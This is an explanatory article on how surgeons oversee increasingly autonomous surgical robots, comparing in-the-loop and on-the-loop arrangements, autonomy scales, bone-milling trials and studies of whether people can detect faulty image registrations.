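# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Oversight of Surgical Automation, and Whether Surgeons' Performance Declines as Autonomy Rises

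## Two ways to oversee a surgical robot, and three meanings of decline

A surgical robot is a powered machine that holds or moves instruments in or against a patient's body. Surgeons first used one in 1985, for brain biopsies. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which the robotic share of general surgery rose from 1.8 per cent in 2012 to 15.1 per cent in 2018. Most of these machines do very little on their own. The da Vinci system copies a surgeon's movements at a console, which engineers call teleoperation. A few robots cut bone or remove tissue along a planned path while the surgeon watches.

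As a robot performs more of an operation, the surgeon's work shifts toward oversight, which takes two basic forms. With a human in the loop, a person must perform or approve each step, so the robot waits if the surgeon does nothing. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while the surgeon watches, and it continues unless the surgeon stops or corrects it.

Whether surgeons get worse as their machines do more depends a good deal on what "worse" means, and people often mean different things by it.

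### Where the terms come from

Arguments about military robots did much to popularize the two phrases. Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions* quotes the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a long-range forecast of what drones would do. In the forecast, humans move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where their job is "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Engadget's article on the same plan, *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009), adds that the people monitoring would keep the authority and the ability to override the machine.

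Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, then gave formal definitions. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does both with no human input or interaction. Five months later, Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched on-the-loop weapons to the Pentagon's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

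*Losing Humanity* also gives a warning that applies well beyond weapons, which is that a person can have the formal power to refuse or stop an action and still have no real influence on the outcome. It counts some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is too limited to matter. It also cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but thought oversight would fail if the operator were merely a "rubber stamp".

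The terms entered European AI policy on 8 April 2019, when a panel of experts appointed by the European Commission presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The Commission repeated the panel's definitions the same day in a communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Human-in-the-loop means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission called "neither possible nor desirable" in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. A third term, human-in-command, covers the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system, and can include the ability to override its decisions.

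The European and military definitions differ slightly. Human Rights Watch defines an on-the-loop weapon by the human's ability to override it, while the Commission's text mentions overriding only under human-in-command. A surgeon who could watch a robot but not stop it would arguably satisfy the European wording. The military sense is more useful here because a supervisor in an operating theatre needs to be able to stop the robot. Even military usage is loose, though. DiNapoli (2026) writes in *The End of the Loop* that "in the loop" generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement". Asking what happens when the human does nothing distinguishes the two kinds of oversight more clearly.

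### Moving the instruments and approving a proposal

Two different jobs count as being in the loop. In the first, the surgeon moves the instruments. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes how this works with a teleoperated robot. The surgeon sits at a console with hand controls and a camera feed, and the software converts each hand movement into the joint movements that bring the tool to the right place. The surgeon never sees this complex conversion, but the tools move only when the surgeon's hands move.

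In the second job, the surgeon approves plans that the machine proposes. Yang, Kang and colleagues outline such a system for operations inside blood vessels. Software would break the procedure into subtasks and present a plan for them to the clinician. Once the clinician approved the plan, the robot would carry it out under close supervision, pausing if it detected a fault.

Both surgeons are in the loop, since neither robot moves without them, but their work differs. The teleoperating surgeon works continuously by hand and uses judgement in every movement. The other surgeon reviews what the machine proposes and approves or rejects it. Unlike teleoperation, which involves no machine suggestions, this work is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement even when the suggestion is wrong.

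### Six levels of autonomy

Engineers more often describe surgical robots by level of autonomy. The usual scale comes from Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017). Their *Science Robotics* editorial, *Medical robotics*, observed that road vehicles had defined levels of automation but medical robots did not, and proposed six. The table gives a surgical example of each level, four of them from the editorial. The Level 1 example is the Mako arm for joint replacement, as Yip and Das describe it. The Level 3 example, a bone-milling robot called the TSolution One, comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

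| Level | What the machine does | Surgical example | Usual arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | A teleoperated robot that scales the surgeon's hand movements | In the loop |
| 1: robot assistance | Guides or limits the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control | The surgeon drives a bone-cutting tool, and the arm holds it inside a planned boundary | In the loop |
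| 2: task autonomy | Performs a specific task that the surgeon starts | The surgeon marks where a running suture should go, and the robot sews it | On the loop once the task has begun |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Works out a strategy, which the surgeon selects or approves | A robot plans the shaping of a patient's bone and then mills it | In the loop for the plan, on the loop for the milling |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operates under a senior surgeon | On the loop |
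| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | A "robotic surgeon", which the editorial placed in the realm of science fiction | Neither |

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for the surgeon. Yang, Cambias and colleagues describe it as a change from continuous to discrete control: up to Level 1 the surgeon steers throughout, and from Level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction and then watches. Few machines in use have crossed that line. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in the clearance records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for 2015 to 2023, and rated 42 of them at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. (Their version of the scale starts at Level 1, and specialists still dispute where particular machines belong.)

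A robot's level doesn't determine its oversight arrangement. The level describes how much of the planning and moving the machine does, while the arrangement describes what happens by default when the human gives no input. A designer can change that default without changing the machine's abilities. For example, two versions of the Level 2 suturing robot could have the same needle and software, but one could halt before each stitch until the surgeon pressed a pedal, while the other could sew the whole seam unless the surgeon pressed it.

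A single operation can also contain both arrangements. Lee and colleagues note that current robots at Levels 2 and 3 require the surgeon to review and decide which automated actions or strategies to run, which is in-the-loop oversight. After the surgeon approves the plan and the TSolution One starts milling, the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool, which is on-the-loop oversight. The classification therefore depends heavily on what counts as one step. If a surgeon approves a plan that takes the robot twenty minutes to carry out, the surgeon is in the loop for a moment and then on the loop for twenty minutes, so calling the whole procedure "human in the loop" would describe only a small part of it.

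A robot's technical ability does not determine how the surgeon oversees it either. Yip and Das reported in 2017 that the da Vinci could move autonomously but was not approved to do so. They also saw little technological reason for the surgeon to hold the Mako's cutting tool, and attributed the design largely to the FDA's approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to hand to a computer.

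### One gallbladder removal, overseen both ways

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Surgeons commonly remove it because of painful gallstones, usually through a few small cuts in the abdomen, guided by a camera. They must clip and cut the small artery and the short tube, called the cystic duct, that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. This is hard because the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine and must be left intact, runs close by. Mistaking it for the cystic duct is the classic serious error of the operation.

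A hypothetical robot could do the work inside the abdomen under either form of oversight. Laboratory robots have done parts of this work. In both cases, a human team decides to operate, makes the incisions, and inserts the camera and instruments, and an assistant at the bedside can press an emergency stop.

The first step is exposure, which means lifting the gallbladder and clearing away the fat and thin tissue that hide the duct and the artery. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon decides where to pull and cut, makes every movement, and stops by holding still. With a robot that works by approval, the software draws the next stroke on the screen, the surgeon accepts or redraws it, and the robot makes that one stroke and stops. With the surgeon on the loop, the robot chooses the strokes and makes them one after another while the surgeon watches the camera image with a foot on a pedal that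 freezes the instruments.

Next, the surgeon or the software has to identify each tube. The rest of the operation depends on this step, which is easy to overlook because nothing moves. In teleoperation, the surgeon identifies the tubes alone. Under approval, the software labels a structure as the cystic duct and the surgeon confirms or rejects the label. With the surgeon on the loop, the robot acts on its own labels, and the surgeon can object only by stopping it.

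The robot then places the clips and makes the cut. A misplaced clip may still be removable, but the cut is irreversible. In the approval version, the robot waits for the surgeon's approval before placing each clip and again before cutting, so if the surgeon looks away to answer a question from the anaesthetist, the instruments stay where they are. In the on-the-loop version, the robot clips and cuts while the surgeon is looking away, so the surgeon misses the chance to intervene.

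Suppose the software has labelled the wrong duct. In the approval version, the injury happens only if the surgeon approves the mistaken proposal, which is a failure of judgement. In the on-the-loop version, it happens if the surgeon doesn't notice the mistake in time, which is a failure of vigilance. There is no reason to assume that a surgeon who is good at avoiding one failure is equally good at avoiding the other.

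The last step is to separate the gallbladder from the liver. The division of labour is the same as during exposure, but waiting is no longer harmless if the liver starts to bleed. A robot that halts for approval leaves the patient bleeding until the surgeon acts. A surgeon who stops an on-the-loop robot takes control at a bad time, because they have to finish the job in a field that is filling with blood. This transfer of control from machine to human is called a handover.

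### What "decline" can mean

In their 2017 editorial, Yang, Cambias and colleagues expected most of the specialist's role to shift toward diagnosis and decision-making as robots gain autonomy, and said that dexterity and basic surgical skills "may decline" as a result. The change in role concerns what surgeons do during an operation, while the decline in skills concerns what they would still be able to do without the robot. A third question is how well they rescue an operation that the robot has begun to get wrong. Each of the three needs its own measurements, and the editorial offered none.

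**Active performance** is the share of the operation that the surgeon carries out personally. One could measure it by minutes at the controls, steps completed or decisions taken, and these measures can give very different results. If the robot handles 45 minutes of a 60-minute gallbladder removal but the surgeon approves every clip and cut, the surgeon's share is 25 per cent by time and 100 per cent by irreversible decisions. Active performance in the sense of hands-on work falls almost by definition as autonomy rises, because automation moves work to the machine. This fall does not by itself show whether the surgeon has become less able or the patient less safe.

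**Takeover performance** is how quickly and how well a supervisor detects a fault and does the task instead of the machine. To measure it, an experimenter can plant faults in a simulated operation and record how many the surgeon catches, how often the surgeon stops a robot that was doing nothing wrong, and how long each stop takes. The delay has to be judged against the task. A stop prevents the injury only if

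time to notice + time to react + time for the robot to halt < time until the damage is done.

If the scissors close two seconds after they reach the wrong duct, a surgeon who needs three seconds to notice and react has no veto in practice. The experimenter must then score the second half of the job, the quality of the work after the handover. (For a surgeon who approves proposals, the nearest equivalent is the share of wrong proposals that the surgeon turns down.)

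Much of this depends on situation awareness, which has three layers: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a 2022 paper on grading the automation of surgical tasks, ranks tasks partly by how much situation awareness they require. Removing damaged tissue requires perception at most, suturing requires understanding, and stopping an acute bleed requires anticipation. A surgeon who takes over during a bleed therefore needs all three at once, after only watching.

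**Unaided skill** is how well a clinician does the task without the automation. Researchers measure it by taking the machine away and scoring the work, and the same 2022 paper lists time, outcome, the path and smoothness of movements, force and accuracy as possible measures. A low score on one day is weak evidence of deskilling, which is a loss of unaided skill caused by relying on automation. To show deskilling, a researcher needs scores from the same clinicians before and after a period of reliance, and preferably a comparison group that went without the automation, because skill can also decline through age, fatigue or a change in the mix of patients. Trainees who never learned to remove a gallbladder by hand have no earlier score for comparison, so the researcher has to compare groups of trainees who learned with and without the machine.

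The three kinds of decline may form a chain, in which surgeons who operate less lose their skill and surgeons who have lost their skill are worse at rescuing an operation. Each link needs its own evidence, though, because one kind of decline can occur without the others. A veteran in the first month with a milling robot has given up most of the cutting but has probably lost none of the ability to do it. The same veteran may still miss a fault because they have watched the robot work correctly all morning. A trainee who has only ever supervised might press the pedal very quickly when something goes wrong but be unable to finish the operation.

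## The 2021 prediction that surgeons will perform less and oversee more

*A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), a short letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, says that as robots gain autonomy, the surgeon's "active performance decreases while in parallel their oversight increases". Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, four researchers at Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies, expanded the letter into an article, *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (2022). Both works are mainly about who is responsible when an operation goes wrong, and neither measured any surgeon's performance.

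The letter argues that surgeons will do less by hand as robots perceive, decide and act more. But machines that act on the physical world can cause harm that people do not foresee. A robot may lose power in the middle of an operation, move when it should not, or drop a piece of a tool into the patient. Someone therefore has to supervise it, and the letter describes a fall in oversight as unlikely "if safety is meant to be ensured". That condition makes this half of the prediction partly a statement about what hospitals ought to do. A hospital could still raise autonomy and reduce the oversight of each patient, for example by asking one surgeon to watch three robots at once.

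### Surgeon, staff and robot at each level

The letter's figure adapts the six-level scale of autonomy to surgery and adds the roles humans play. The 2022 article describes the surgeon moving from performing the operation to overseeing it, the robot moving the opposite way, and the support staff staying essential throughout. It also assigns a type of control to each part of the scale.

At Levels 0 and 1, the surgeon and the robot share control. The surgeon carries out the procedure while the robot steadies the instrument. The software may divide the workspace into safe, close, boundary and forbidden zones, with the robot pushing back harder as the cutting tool nears tissue the surgeon should not damage. The article's example is Yomi, a dental robot. At this stage the robot checks the surgeon's movements, which may explain the odd idea that a robot starts out in an oversight role.

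Level 2, in the article's version, is teleoperation with nothing pre-programmed or autonomous, as with the da Vinci.

At Levels 3 and 4, the robot performs some parts of the operation by itself. The surgeon works out or selects the strategy and then supervises. The examples are PROBOT, a prostate robot, and ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot and the forerunner of the TSolution One. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) add in *On Healthcare Robots*, a longer report from the same year as the letter, that a surgeon in this position no longer takes a direct part in performing the surgery.

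The prediction does not fit Level 5 well, because the scale defines that level as needing no human. The need for oversight could grow up to Level 4 and then disappear at Level 5, which the paper describes as a distant prospect.

The support staff's work changes least. At every level they position the patient and help place the ports, the small openings through which the instruments enter. They also help configure the robot, which matters more when the robot relies on its settings and sensors instead of a surgeon's hands. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite a finding that incorrect configuration and settings accounted for nearly 43 per cent of reported equipment-related failures in surgery. They use it to show that humans remain essential, though their earlier letter noted that such failures also encourage researchers to remove humans altogether. The figure is consistent with both views because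 it shows that setup matters, but not who or what would do it best.

### Two meanings of oversight

The letter presents its prediction as a correction to a worry it attributes to the 2017 editorial by Yang and colleagues, that human oversight will decrease as robots become more autonomous. The 2022 article goes further and says the editorial states this.

The editorial says less than that. It uses the words "decreasing human oversight" once, in a sentence about malfunctions, which says that the risk of harm will increase as robots perceive, decide and act more with less human oversight. Elsewhere it describes the surgeon monitoring the robot at Level 2 and a doctor supervising it at Level 4, and it says that the physician keeps significant control from Level 1 to Level 4.

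The two sides also seem to mean different things by "oversight". Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues use the dictionary sense of supervising a person or their work, which is a job that grows as the robot does more. In the editorial, oversight seems to mean how closely a human checks what the robot does.

As robots become more autonomous, surgeons can spend more time supervising while checking a smaller share of the robot's movements. Suppose a surgeon teleoperates a robot for an hour. The surgeon decides every movement and has nothing to supervise, because the robot does nothing by itself. If a newer robot does 45 of those minutes alone, the surgeon supervises for 45 minutes but checks only some of the robot's movements.

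The editorial and the 2022 article still disagree about Level 3. The editorial says that a Level 3 robot can perform a task "without close oversight". If so, the surgeon might supervise less than at Level 2. The 2022 article replies by listing what humans still do: choose the robot's strategy, position the patient, configure the machine and care for the patient before surgery. Most of this is preparation, and surgical teams also position and prepare patients for surgery without robots. The list shows that humans remain involved, but not that oversight grows with autonomy. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch may have objected largely to the editorial's wording, which they say could suggest that surgery is heading towards operations without humans.

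*A Review on the Form and Complexity of Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) describes a debate between scholars who expect autonomy to reduce human participation and scholars who expect more complex interaction between surgeon and robot. They could both be right, since a surgeon could do less overall and find the remaining work harder.

The letter's prediction could come true even if surgeons got worse at taking over from the system, because neither meaning of oversight covers how well they oversee. A surgeon could spend more time supervising and catch fewer errors.

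### From doing less to losing skill

Active performance in the letter means the surgeon's part in carrying out the operation, so the prediction is about how work is divided, not about surgeons' ability. The letter does not discuss the editorial's suggestion that surgical skills may decline.

To get from a smaller share of the work to a loss of skill, one has to assume that the skill needs regular practice and that watching a robot does not provide it. One also has to assume that the surgeon gets too little practice elsewhere, which is easy to forget. For a given task, a rough measure of a surgeon's yearly practice is

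hands-on practice = N × (1 − r + r × a),

where N is the number of operations, r is the fraction done with the robot, and a is the share of the task that the surgeon still does by hand in those operations.

Suppose a surgeon does 100 knee replacements a year and has a robot that does all the bone cutting, so that a, the surgeon's share of the cutting in each robotic operation, is zero. If the surgeon uses the robot in 40 of the operations, 60 are left to cut by hand. If the surgeon uses it in 90, only 10 are left, which is a sixth of the practice, although a is still zero. Deskilling follows only if the remaining practice, including any on simulators, is less than the skill requires. The required amount probably varies by skill, and the Leiden paper does not estimate it. For trainees, the question is whether they get enough practice to acquire the skill at all.

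Which tasks the robot takes over also matters. A surgeon who no longer does routine suturing may still control bleeding by hand every week, and an emergency is more likely to require control of bleeding. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* mentions a further concern, that using autonomous functions may make surgeons more reliant on them.

In their 2022 article, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues do worry about skill, but for a different reason. If a robot stalls, the surgeon has to take over at once and finish the operation, and the patient may come to harm if the surgeon is inexperienced or the handover takes too long. The researchers blame inadequate training, having found no standard curriculum and courses that mostly taught surgeons to operate a particular robot. They recommend practice on simulators and real tissue, and want surgeons to learn to supervise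 semi-autonomous robots the way experienced surgeons supervise trainees.

That comparison has a weakness. A senior surgeon can supervise a trainee well partly because they have done the operation many times. A surgeon who has only supervised a robot would not have that experience, so the proposed training would have to supply it another way.

### How autonomous surgical robots are now

Lee and colleagues' review of FDA-cleared robots found 86 per cent at Level 1 and only 6 per cent at Level 3, whereas the letter states that "most surgical robots are at level 3". If the letter were right, most surgeons who use robots would already be approving plans and watching machines carry them out.

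The reviewers searched two FDA databases for decisions since the start of 2015, along with a device registry they could not filter by date. They screened 37,981 records, read 6,445 reports in full, and matched 1,620 of them to 49 distinct robots, counting all versions of a robot as one. They left out radiotherapy robots because these make no incision.

The count covers only the United States, and a single researcher did the screening, using regulatory documents and company websites. Each robot counts once, however often surgeons use it, so the percentages are shares of robot models, not of operations. The reviewers rated each robot by its most autonomous capability, which would tend to make the robots look more autonomous than they are in use, but most were still rated Level 1.

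Autonomy among cleared robots was rising, but slowly and from a low base. The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015. In the reviewers' data, it cleared no new Level 3 robots from 2016 to the end of 2023. During that period it cleared three new Level 2 robots, two in 2017 and one in 2023.

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) give a similar, more recent description in *Surgery 4.0*, based on expert judgement rather than a count. They write that most of what people call robotic surgery is telemanipulation at Level 1, entirely under the surgeon's control.

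The letter's claim also conflicts with a 2022 article by the same authors, which says that most robotic surgery uses teleoperation or shared control (Levels 0 to 2) and that even the most sophisticated robots in use are at Level 3. Perhaps the claim was about the most advanced robots rather than most robots. The letter's prediction about the direction of change could still be right despite this mistake, but the change has barely begun for most surgeons who use robots.

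### One robot, several levels

Some of the confusion comes from the scale itself. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) lists milestones in the field and gives each a level. Its ratings are inconsistent with other authors' and sometimes with each other.

| Source | Teleoperated surgery | Robotic bone milling |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (2017) | 0 | Not rated |
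| Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2022) | 2 (da Vinci) | 3 to 4 (ROBODOC) |
| Rivero-Moreno and colleagues (2024) | 0 in one entry, 2 in another (da Vinci) | 0 in one entry, 2 in another (ROBODOC); 3 (TSolution One) |
| Lee and colleagues (2024) | 1 (da Vinci) | 3 (TSolution One) |
| Gumbs and colleagues (2026) | 1 | 4 |

Much of the difference in the da Vinci's rating comes from where each scale starts. The 2017 editorial puts teleoperated robots at Level 0, and *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio et al., 2021) puts most commercial platforms there too. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for surgery without a robot, so they put teleoperation at Level 1. They based their scale partly on the 2022 Leiden article, which puts the da Vinci at Level 2.

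With bone milling, the problem is different: whether to base the level on the planning or the cutting. Lee and colleagues choose Level 3 because the TSolution One's software designs a plan for the individual patient. Gumbs and colleagues choose Level 4 because the machine removes the bone by itself under supervision. But the surgeon approves the plan beforehand, and the 2017 editorial reserves Level 4 for robots that make medical decisions. The editorial's definitions would point to Level 2 if the surgeon drew up the plan and the robot only carried it out.

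Even the label "Level 3" can be misleading, because scales differ. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, a survey on blame for surgical harm, uses a scale with only three levels. Level 2 robots carry out a surgeon's plan, and Level 3 robots make most or all of the decisions.

These differences undermine any claim that performance falls "with level". In the Leiden paper's own version of the levels, the robot helps to guide the surgeon's hand at Levels 0 and 1, while at Level 2 the surgeon makes every movement from a console with no autonomous help. The surgeon's active performance doesn't fall between those levels, and may even rise. The milestones of Rivero-Moreno and colleagues can reverse the expected order, because they put ROBODOC's preparation of a thigh bone in 1992 at Level 0 and a da Vinci operation in 2005 at Level 2.

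Even a correct autonomy rating may not show how much the surgeon does in a particular operation. Lee and colleagues put the CorPath GRX, a robot for procedures inside blood vessels, at Level 2 because it has a set of automated movements, but the clinician otherwise controls it with a joystick and a touch screen. A clinician who rarely used the automated movements would still do nearly all of the steering. To find out whether surgeons perform less, a researcher would have to record whether the surgeon or the robot made each movement and decision.

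## Robots that mill bone while the surgeon watches

In bone milling it is easy to record who did what, because the robot makes the cut without the surgeon touching the tool. Surgeons have worked this way since 1992, when ROBODOC first prepared a patient's thigh bone for a hip replacement, so ROBODOC and the TSolution One have one of the longest clinical records of on-the-loop surgery. Gumbs and colleagues point out that laser eye surgery follows a similar pattern. The surgeon sets the parameters and fixes the eye to the machine, and the laser then makes its programmed cuts under supervision.

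In a hip replacement, the surgeon removes the worn ball at the top of the thigh bone and fits a metal stem into the bone's hollow shaft. Cement holds some stems in place, but others rely on bone growing onto the metal, so the cavity has to match the stem closely. Surgeons usually shape this cavity with a rasp. *Evidence for robots*, a review of clinical studies, describes the hope that ROBODOC, by milling the cavity precisely, would improve the fit, help bone grow in, and reduce failures and thigh pain.

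### From the scan to the cut

The procedure starts with a CT scan, which gives a three-dimensional image of the bone. The surgeon uses a planning computer called ORTHODOC to choose an implant and place it in the image. The implant's position determines which bone the robot will remove. The surgeon then approves the plan.

In the operating theatre, the surgeon opens the hip by hand and exposes the bone, and the team holds the bone still relative to the robot. The next step is registration, which aligns the robot's coordinates and the surgical plan with the patient's anatomy. The plan gives the cavity's position in the scan's coordinates, so the software finds its position in the room by matching features of the real bone to the same features in the scan. The surgeon accepts the match or repeats the step.

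The surgeon is in the loop until milling starts, then on the loop, ready to stop the machine. The TSolution One cannot distinguish between types of tissue, as Rivero-Moreno and colleagues note, and carries out its scheduled cuts regardless, so the surgeon has to notice if a tendon lies in the cutter's path.

After the robot mills the cavity, the surgeon fits the implant and closes the wound by hand. If the robot cannot finish, the surgeon completes the cavity with ordinary instruments, which surgeons call converting to a manual procedure.

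Bone suits this kind of oversight fairly well because it is rigid and the team can hold it still. A half-milled cavity can usually wait while the surgeon thinks, so the handover is much less urgent than one during a bleed. But milled bone can't be put back, so the surgeon still has to notice a mistake in time.

### A randomized trial from 2003

The trial that Honl and colleagues published in 2003 gives some of the worst results for ROBODOC. Two surgeons performed the operations at one German centre, according to *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip arthroplasty*, a review of randomized trials. They operated through the front and side of the hip and used cementless implants. The patients' average age was about 71. Of the 154 patients, 80 had the manual operation, leaving 74 in the robotic group. The researchers followed them for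 up to 24 months with clinical examinations and X-rays.

The surgeons had to convert the robotic operation to a manual one in 13 of the 74 patients (18 per cent), and *Evidence for robots* attributes this to system failure. The robotic operations also took a long time.

*Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports more complications in the robotic group. Eleven hips (18 per cent) dislocated after robotic surgery and three (4 per cent) after manual surgery. Nine robotic patients (15 per cent) needed revision surgery, compared with two manual patients (3 per cent), both of whom had infections. Excluding infections, the reoperation rate was 15 per cent in the robotic group and zero in the manual group.

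These percentages use 61 robotic patients as the total, which is 74 minus 13, so the comparison seems to leave out the converted patients. If so, it covers only patients whose operations the robot finished. Results for patients whose operations a surgeon had to finish would tell us more about takeover performance.

The dislocations are not evidence that the surgeons supervised badly. The trial compared two ways of operating, and when a robot follows a poor plan perfectly, even an attentive surgeon has nothing to correct. *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty* also cautions that good results in hip replacement usually depend on several factors.

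Other early studies favored the robot. In a laboratory comparison on 14 cadaver thigh bones, ROBODOC reproduced the planned rotation of the stem more accurately than surgeons working by hand. In a clinical trial with 71 patients, the ROBODOC group had fewer severe embolic events, in which material enters the bloodstream and can block a vessel. Nishihara and colleagues reported that five thigh bones cracked during surgery in the hand-rasping group, a statistically significant difference from the robotic group.

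The Honl trial's results appeared in 2003, before the FDA approved ROBODOC in 2008 and before the TSolution One performed its first total knee replacement, in South Korea in 2012. Although the trial is old, it still shows that a hospital can supervise every robotic operation and get worse results than it gets with manual surgery.

### When the surgeon has to finish by hand

Conversions were less common in an early series of knee replacements. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes the first 100 that Martin Börner performed with ROBODOC in Frankfurt, where surgeons began using the robot for knees in 2000. Technical problems led to five conversions, all successful. The robot restored the leg to the planned alignment in 97 cases and to within one degree of it in the other three. Operating time fell from 130 minutes for the first case to between 90 and 100 minutes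 by the end of the series.

One figure comes from hips in a randomized trial and the other from knees in one surgeon's series, so the difference between 18 and 5 per cent doesn't show that the robot improved. Neither is a good estimate for a robot on sale today, because conversion rates depend on the version of the machine, the joint and the team's experience.

Both figures show why manual skill still matters. In each of these conversions, the patient was already on the table with an open joint and possibly a partly milled bone. The surgeon could not wait for a repair, so someone in the room had to be able to do the operation without the robot.

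The surgeons in the Honl trial were probably well prepared for this, because the trial required 80 manual operations at the same centre, more than half of all its hips. A surgeon who used a milling robot for every patient, with 100 knee replacements a year and a conversion rate of 5 per cent, would cut only five knees by hand, all of them unplanned. If the conversion rate fell to 1 per cent, fewer patients would need a manual rescue, but the surgeon would perform only one a year.

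Conversion rates measure how often surgeons had to take over, but not how well they did it. The Honl trial followed up on patients' recovery and the position of their implants, and "successful" in the knee series means only that the surgeon completed the operation, so neither result measures manual skill. A researcher could come closer to measuring it by comparing the operating time, fit and alignment of converted operations with those of planned manual ones by the same surgeons, then checking whether the gap widened as the surgeons relied more on the robot.

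Conversions after a robot stalls are also limited as evidence of takeover performance, because they test only whether the surgeon can do the task in the machine's place. The surgeon doesn't have to detect the problem, since the machine has visibly stopped. A registration error is much harder to notice, and it tests the surgeon's ability to detect a problem.

### A precise cut in the wrong place

Registration gives the robot a rule for converting each point in the scan into a point in the room:

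position in the room = R × position in the scan + t,

where R is a rotation and t is a shift. If the shift is wrong by 3 mm, the whole cavity moves by 3 mm. If the rotation is wrong, the error grows with distance from the point around which the plan has turned. It is roughly the distance multiplied by the angle in radians, so an error of one degree displaces the cut by about 2.6 mm at a distance of 150 mm.

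If the registration is wrong, the robot still mills accurately. The cavity has the planned size and a smooth surface, but it is in the wrong part of the bone. The robot's movement looks normal, and the monitor may not reveal the error either. If the monitor uses the same registration to draw the tool, it shows the tool inside the planned cavity even though the cut is in the wrong place.

Cho (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, says that current robots typically carry out their plans without independently verifying the registration, so a registration error leads to a misplaced instrument or implant unless the system or a person detects it. Surgeons working by hand can notice and correct for small misalignments as they go. Cho also reports that an automatic check developed by Varnavas and colleagues in 2015 failed in more than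 6 per cent of cases, even in the narrow application they designed it for.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgical society SAGES, warns that registration failures can lead directly to surgical errors and that regulatory frameworks lack standardized measures of registration performance. The warning concerns visual displays laid over the surgical field, but a milling robot depends on the same kind of alignment.

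The best time to catch the error is before milling starts, when the surgeon accepts or rejects the registration. The safety of the on-the-loop phase depends on this in-the-loop decision.

### Whether people can see a bad registration

A group at Johns Hopkins University has run several experiments on this decision, using a form of registration in which software matches flat X-ray images from the operation to an earlier three-dimensional scan. Not all milling robots register this way, but the person has a similar job of judging whether the proposed alignment is good enough.

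In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) asked 22 participants to assess simulated misalignments of varying size on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. They compared a neutral display with two new ones, one that guided the viewer's attention and one that suggested which features should correspond.

Laboratory participants know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, so a second experiment made the setting more realistic. In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 21 university volunteers in an office, then randomly assigned some to a mock operating room. The task simulated an operation that requires inserting a needle precisely into a vertebra. Whenever a participant in the mock operating room accepted a registration, a robot arm moved a surgical wire as if inserting it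 into a draped dummy. The researchers analysed 18 people, nine in each setting, who each judged six cases.

In a third experiment, reported in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model to judge whether registrations of the pelvis were acceptable, defined as an average error below 2 mm at known anatomical landmarks. Five people with engineering backgrounds judged 12 cases alone, 12 with the AI's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation.

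| Experiment | People analysed | Condition | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho, Grupp and colleagues | 22 | Best display, same error limit for all displays | 65.1% |
| | | Best display, separate limit for each display | 70.4% |
| Cho, Wu and colleagues | 18 | Office | 70% |
| | | Mock operating room | 73% |
| Cho, Do and colleagues | 5 | No AI | 54.7% |
| | | With the AI's verdict | 71% |
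| | | With the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| | None | AI alone | 76% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question, so these people could see something, but not reliably. The more realistic setting changed their behaviour more than their results. Participants in the mock operating room clicked about twice as often to inspect the overlay and reported a larger increase in workload. They were also slightly more accurate, but with nine people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

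The results with AI look better than they are. About 72 per cent of the registrations in the model's full test set were unacceptable, and the researchers weighted participants' scores to reflect that set. Someone who rejected every registration without looking would therefore have scored about 72 per cent, slightly more than the people who had the AI's help. Rejecting every registration would prevent bad cuts, but it would also keep the robot from ever operating.

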